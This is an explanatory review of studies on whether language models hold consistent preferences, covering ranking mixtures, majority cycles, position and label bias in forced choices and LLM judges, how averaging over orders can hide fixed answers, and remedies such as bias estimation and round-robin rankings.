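Chawla and colleagues think each language model switches between several consistent rankings. To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each of which sometimes replaces its choice with a coin flip. They calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally.

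On the Moral Machine dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Answers from human participants gave 2.57. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protects people such as doctors and executives. Several rankings also appeared on factual questions, where they are harder to interpret as competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest city in two components but 41st in its dominant one. (Denver is actually 19th.)

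To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the missing choices. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. But the researchers did not compare it with a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, so the improvement may show only that a single Bradley-Terry model is too rigid.

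The mixture also fails to explain many of the violations it was meant to explain. The last column below shows how much further the real answers fell short of the strong rule than the simulated ones did, in percentage points (the median over the separate wordings and orders):

| Model and task | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Moral Machine | 4.89 | 7.8 |
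| GPT-OSS 20B, Moral Machine | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, city populations | 1.11 | 0.02 |

The fit finds only one ranking for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, yet the two models have almost the same excess. If switching between rankings caused the violations, they should be small where there is only one ranking. In the last row, the excess is statistically significant but too small to matter.

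### How common are majority cycles?

Wasson and colleagues found at least one majority cycle in 24 of 60 sets of choices, a count that the other studies do not provide. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from each model, which avoids the sampling error of repeated questions. The sets cover five models, six levels of severity and two presentation orders, and each set compares violations of seven moral principles.

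The models avoided cycles in 60% of sets, compared with the 0.24% expected from random choices. Seven options form 21 pairs, which gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible combinations of answers, and only 5,040 of these are consistent rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with no cycle in 10 of its 12 sets. No single utility function fits the choices in any of the 24 sets with cycles, even if the options have unequal variances.

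Position could explain some of these cycles, because each set used only one order. Of the 30 combinations of model and severity, 8 had a cycle in only one order and another 8 had cycles in both.

The study also counts against the mixture explanation, because only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with any mixture of consistent rankings. But the test is strict and allows no margin for error. If a model chooses A over B and B over C every time, but A over C only 99% of the time, it fails because the sum P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is 1.01, just over the limit of 1.

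Averaging each model's 12 sets removed most of the violations, and four of the five models then satisfied both the weak rule and the mixture's conditions. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. A survey that pools answers over different wordings, orders or scenarios can therefore find a consistent ranking that the model did not follow in any one wording, order or scenario.

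### Adding a third option

If a fixed utility function determines a model's choices, adding a third option may lead the model to choose the new one, but it should not reverse the choice between the original two. Comparing only two options at a time cannot test this. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Upadhyay tested it with four small open-weight models that recommended films. The models violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases and the rule about adding options in 30–59%. In 37–65% of cases, they violated a related rule that a film chosen from a long list should also be chosen when the list is shortened but still includes it.

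Random answers and position bias could cause some of these failures, since changing the length of a list also changes where the films appear. But the gap suggests that a low rate of cycles does not reliably predict how a model chooses from longer lists, as a recommender usually must.

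## Order effects in preference tests and in models used as judges

When GPT-4o chooses between a car and $3,000, it answers "A" whichever option has that label. When the sum is $1,000 or $10,000, it chooses the same option regardless of the label. Mazeika and colleagues give this example in an appendix to *Utility Engineering* to support their view that a model expresses indifference when it gives the same letter in both orders.

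Their main evidence is that utility functions fitted to the answers of many models predicted held-out pairs markedly more accurately with order averaging than without it. They think this happens because averaging records a tie when a model picks the same letter in both orders. Each model also tends to favor the same letter whenever it is unsure. On pairs where confidence is below 70%, GPT-4o often favors A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favors B.

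A simple model shows why the better fit doesn't settle the matter. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Suppose the content of an option adds d to its log-odds, while position adds b if the option comes first and subtracts b if it comes second. With d = 1 and b = 3, the chances of picking the option are:

| Presentation | Log-odds | Chance of picking the option |
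|---|---|---|
| Shown first | 1 + 3 = 4 | 98% |
| Shown second | 1 − 3 = −2 | 12% |
| Average of both orders | | 55% |
| No position bias | 1 | 73% |

This chooser has a real preference but nearly always takes the first option. Averaging would improve the fit here too, because it cancels b, which is unrelated to the options' value. We should therefore expect the better fit whether position bias indicates indifference or outweighs a weak preference. The car example also fits both readings, since d could be smaller than b at $3,000 and larger at the other two sums.

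Making one option slightly better, as in Thornley's test for indifference, would distinguish the two readings, but the three sums in the example are too far apart for that test to work here.

Averaging also leaves less information than the 55% suggests. If the chooser in the table gives ten answers in each order, its preferred option wins a majority of the 20 only about 65% of the time, ties 30% of the time and loses 5%. Without position bias, it would win 98% of the time.

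This complicates the finding that coherence rises with capability. Mazeika and colleagues note that order effects become rarer in larger models. If the bias b shrinks while d stays the same, both confidence and accuracy rise, even though the underlying values are no more coherent. Shrinking bias could explain part of the trend, but working out how much would require separate estimates of b and d for each model.

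### When position decides

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and allowed only a one-token answer. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models favored one label over the other by at least 95 to 5 on average. Models facing a tie usually settle on a fixed answer, as Mazeika and colleagues say, but that doesn't mean a fixed answer always indicates a tie.

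For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster also counted how often a model chose the same position in both orders, so that position and not content decided the choice:

| Type of pair | Position decided | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% (0 of 1,260) | 0% |
| The higher return comes with higher risk | 14% | 4–20% |
| Equal value according to the fitted utility function | 42% | 27–59% |

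Position matters most when the options are close, which both readings predict. The researchers counted the more probable answer as the choice, so an indifferent model with any position bias would choose the same position every time. In the last row, the models did so in only 42% of pairs, so they were not indifferent between many of these "equal" portfolios. The 14% in the paper's appendix contradicts its main text, which says that position bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same and so has no economic consequence.

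A model can have a strong position bias and still have transitive preferences. Buchanan and Foster removed the bias by comparing the log-odds in the two orders, then measured how often a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Random answers would score 50%. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 95.7%, and four of them scored 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85.7%, although the paper's text gives 95.7% as the minimum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% even though it always picked the same label when the portfolios were identical. But portfolios that differ in only two numbers are much easier to rank consistently than jokes or moral dilemmas.

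### When averaging hides a fixed answer

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show how averaging results over both orders can make a model look neutral. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about competing values and collected 40 answers to each, 20 in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, whichever side was labeled B. Averaged over both orders, it chose each side exactly 50% of the time, the same as a model that finds the two sides evenly balanced.

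The researchers call a dilemma "position-locked" if the model picks the same letter more often in both orders. A model choosing at random would be locked on 34% of dilemmas, or about six of the 18. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus 4.8 on 11. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which is not clearly more than chance.

These locks mostly did not persist when the researchers accessed the same model another way, as they should have if they expressed indifference to the dilemmas. Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line tool, 39% through the programming interface (API), and 22% with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 100% to 22% when the researchers switched to its API with reasoning on.

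The choices also became much firmer. Won and colleagues measure firmness on a scale from 0, where every dilemma averages 50%, to 1, where every answer favors the same side. Firmness rose from 0.06 to 0.63 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 0.34 to 0.64 for Opus 4.8. Opus's entire rise came from the move to the API, before reasoning was turned on.

The original 50% averages cannot show that the models were neutral, because models that barely engaged with the dilemmas would produce the same averages. The new conditions may have created preferences that did not exist before, and Won and colleagues do not claim that the later answers reveal a model's true values.

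Asking a model to reason before it chooses does not reliably reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster told four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, position bias grew in all four, and it grew more than the influence of the portfolios' content did. In Qwen3 8B, the bias also changed direction.

### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

Forced choices alone can't show how often a chooser regards two options as tied. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* with a simple construction. A 60/40 split between options A and B could come from a chooser that never sees a tie, or from one that sees a tie half the time, prefers A 30% of the time and B 20%, and breaks its ties 60/40.

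*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models compared the values in the abstract and also chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that put those values in conflict. In the expanded version of each task, they could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one option.

Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers in the abstract comparisons were neutral. The researchers dropped these and ranked the values by the remaining answers. For most models, the new ranking matched the forced choices in the dilemmas better than a ranking from forced abstract comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This suggests that the forced comparisons had mixed firm preferences with many weak ones. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation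 fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices were left to produce a stable ranking.

A model that answers "Depends" may have no preference between the options as described, or it may need more detail to choose. A habit of avoiding commitment could also produce neutral answers, which some Mistral models gave in nearly all the dilemmas. A direct test of the indifference claim would check whether order decides the forced choice in the same pairs that receive "Equal Preference".

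### A lean towards a place or towards a letter

In the standard format the first option is always labeled A, so a model that keeps answering "A" may favor the first position or the letter itself. If being first adds p to the log-odds of choosing an option and being labeled A adds q, swapping the contents of the two options gives only the sum, p + q. Repeating the swap with the first option labeled B and the second labeled A gives p − q, and the two results together determine p and q.

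Averaging over both orders cancels a lean towards a label as well as a lean towards a position, so the averaged preferences don't depend on which one a model has. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because changing the labels can't remove a lean towards a position. Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests a lean towards position, but they mention this only in a footnote and give no figures.

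### Position bias in judge models

Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide which of two texts is better. They use the verdicts to rank other models and can also use them as training data, so an order effect can change a leaderboard or put errors into a new model's training data.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped establish the practice of using models as judges. Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but they also documented position bias and proposed asking twice with the texts swapped. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how often a verdict stays the same after a swap and which position the judge favors when the verdict changes. Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends heavily on the gap in quality between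 the texts, much as it depended on the gap in value between portfolios.

Recent judges differ greatly in how order affects them. Zhang and colleagues had three models compare summaries of news articles in both orders and allowed them to answer "tie". The first column of figures below shows their estimates converted to the b used above, where a negative value means a lean towards the second text. The next column is calculated from b, ignoring ties.

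| Judge | b | Chance of choosing the second of two equal texts | Verdicts that changed with order | Second text chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% | 908 | 794 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 76% | 329 | 273 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.22 | 55% | 142 | 68 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 could have declared a tie, yet in 794 comparisons it chose the second text in both orders. This doesn't fit well with the claim that a fixed answer is a substitute for "neither". DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no lean here but was locked on all 18 of Won and colleagues' dilemmas. Position bias therefore depends on the task and on how researchers access the model, so a low figure on one test doesn't guarantee a low figure on another.

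### How judges' cycles affect rankings

The AlpacaEval leaderboard ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of one fixed baseline model. This ranking can depend on the baseline. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks first. With B as the baseline, A ranks first, and with A as the baseline, C ranks first.

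Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether model rankings depend on the baseline. They used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Against Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 67%, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo moved ahead, winning 72% of the time to GPT-4o's 68%.

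Such a reversal does not require a majority cycle, and Xu and colleagues found no majority cycles when they averaged over all the instructions and both orders. They did find cycles on individual instructions. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and the rate was highest for the set whose models were closest in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips, and reversing the order changed at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

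GPT-4 Turbo showed position bias in 178 of its 180 cycles across the four sets, meaning that swapping the texts changed at least one of the three verdicts. Xu and colleagues cite the other two as evidence that the judge's reasoning is itself non-transitive, but two cycles among the 1,138 cases with stable verdicts are weak support for that.

The 178 don't prove that position caused the cycles either, because both swaps and cycles are more likely when the texts are similar in quality. Better evidence is that pooling both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles among the order-sensitive cases than assigning the order at random, so position bias must cause some cycles.

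To remove the dependence on a baseline, Xu and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4% after a correction for response length. A stricter measure of rank agreement rose from 82.1% to 86.3%.

The improvement is modest, and the cycles remain. The Bradley-Terry model fits the best single scale to them, so adding or removing a competitor could still change the order of two others. A round robin of 20 models also takes 190 pairings instead of 19. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of pairings needed to add a new model by matching it against only a few opponents close to its estimated level, with almost no loss of accuracy.

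### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask each question in both orders. This doubles the number of questions, and as the position locks show, it can make a model that always picks the same position look neutral between the options. Reporting how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped would reveal this.

The more options a model chooses from, the more orders a test needs to use. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found position bias even in judges that score a single text. The bias arises because the judge picks a score from an ordered list of descriptions. Reordering the list changed the top-rated response on 15% to 41% of prompts. For the judges that improved, using three orderings gave about two-thirds of the benefit of using ten. Agreement with human ratings rose mainly for judges with a strong position bias, since a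 judge without that bias can still have poor judgment.

In the AlpacaEval experiments, prompting the judge to reason before choosing reduced position bias but produced more preference cycles. Allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles.

Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with the same log-odds model as the example above, and points out that averaging distorts the strength of preferences. Suppose b = 3, A is better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 2. The averaged rates for A over B and B over C are both 63%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those rates would predict that A beats C 75% of the time, but the averaged rate is 87%. Estimating b separately avoids this error.

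Estimating a judge's bias towards the first text, b, doesn't require asking about every pair in both orders. If a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, the log-odds of choosing the first text in each pair add up to 3b, because the values of the texts cancel. This assumes that b stays constant for each judge, but Buchanan and Foster's results cast doubt on that. For Qwen3 8B, they estimated a bias of 0.30 towards the first portfolio on one set of pairs and 0.97 towards the second portfolio on another.

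Developers who train their own judges can also change the training data. They can include each pair in both orders, with the same text marked as better each time. This requires access to the model's weights and a longer training run. They can also filter out pairs whose verdict changes after a swap, but this removes the close comparisons, which are often the ones that matter. In Xu and colleagues' four sets, keeping only the instructions with stable verdicts would cut GPT-4 Turbo's cycle rate from 5.6% to 0.2% but discard 65% of the data.
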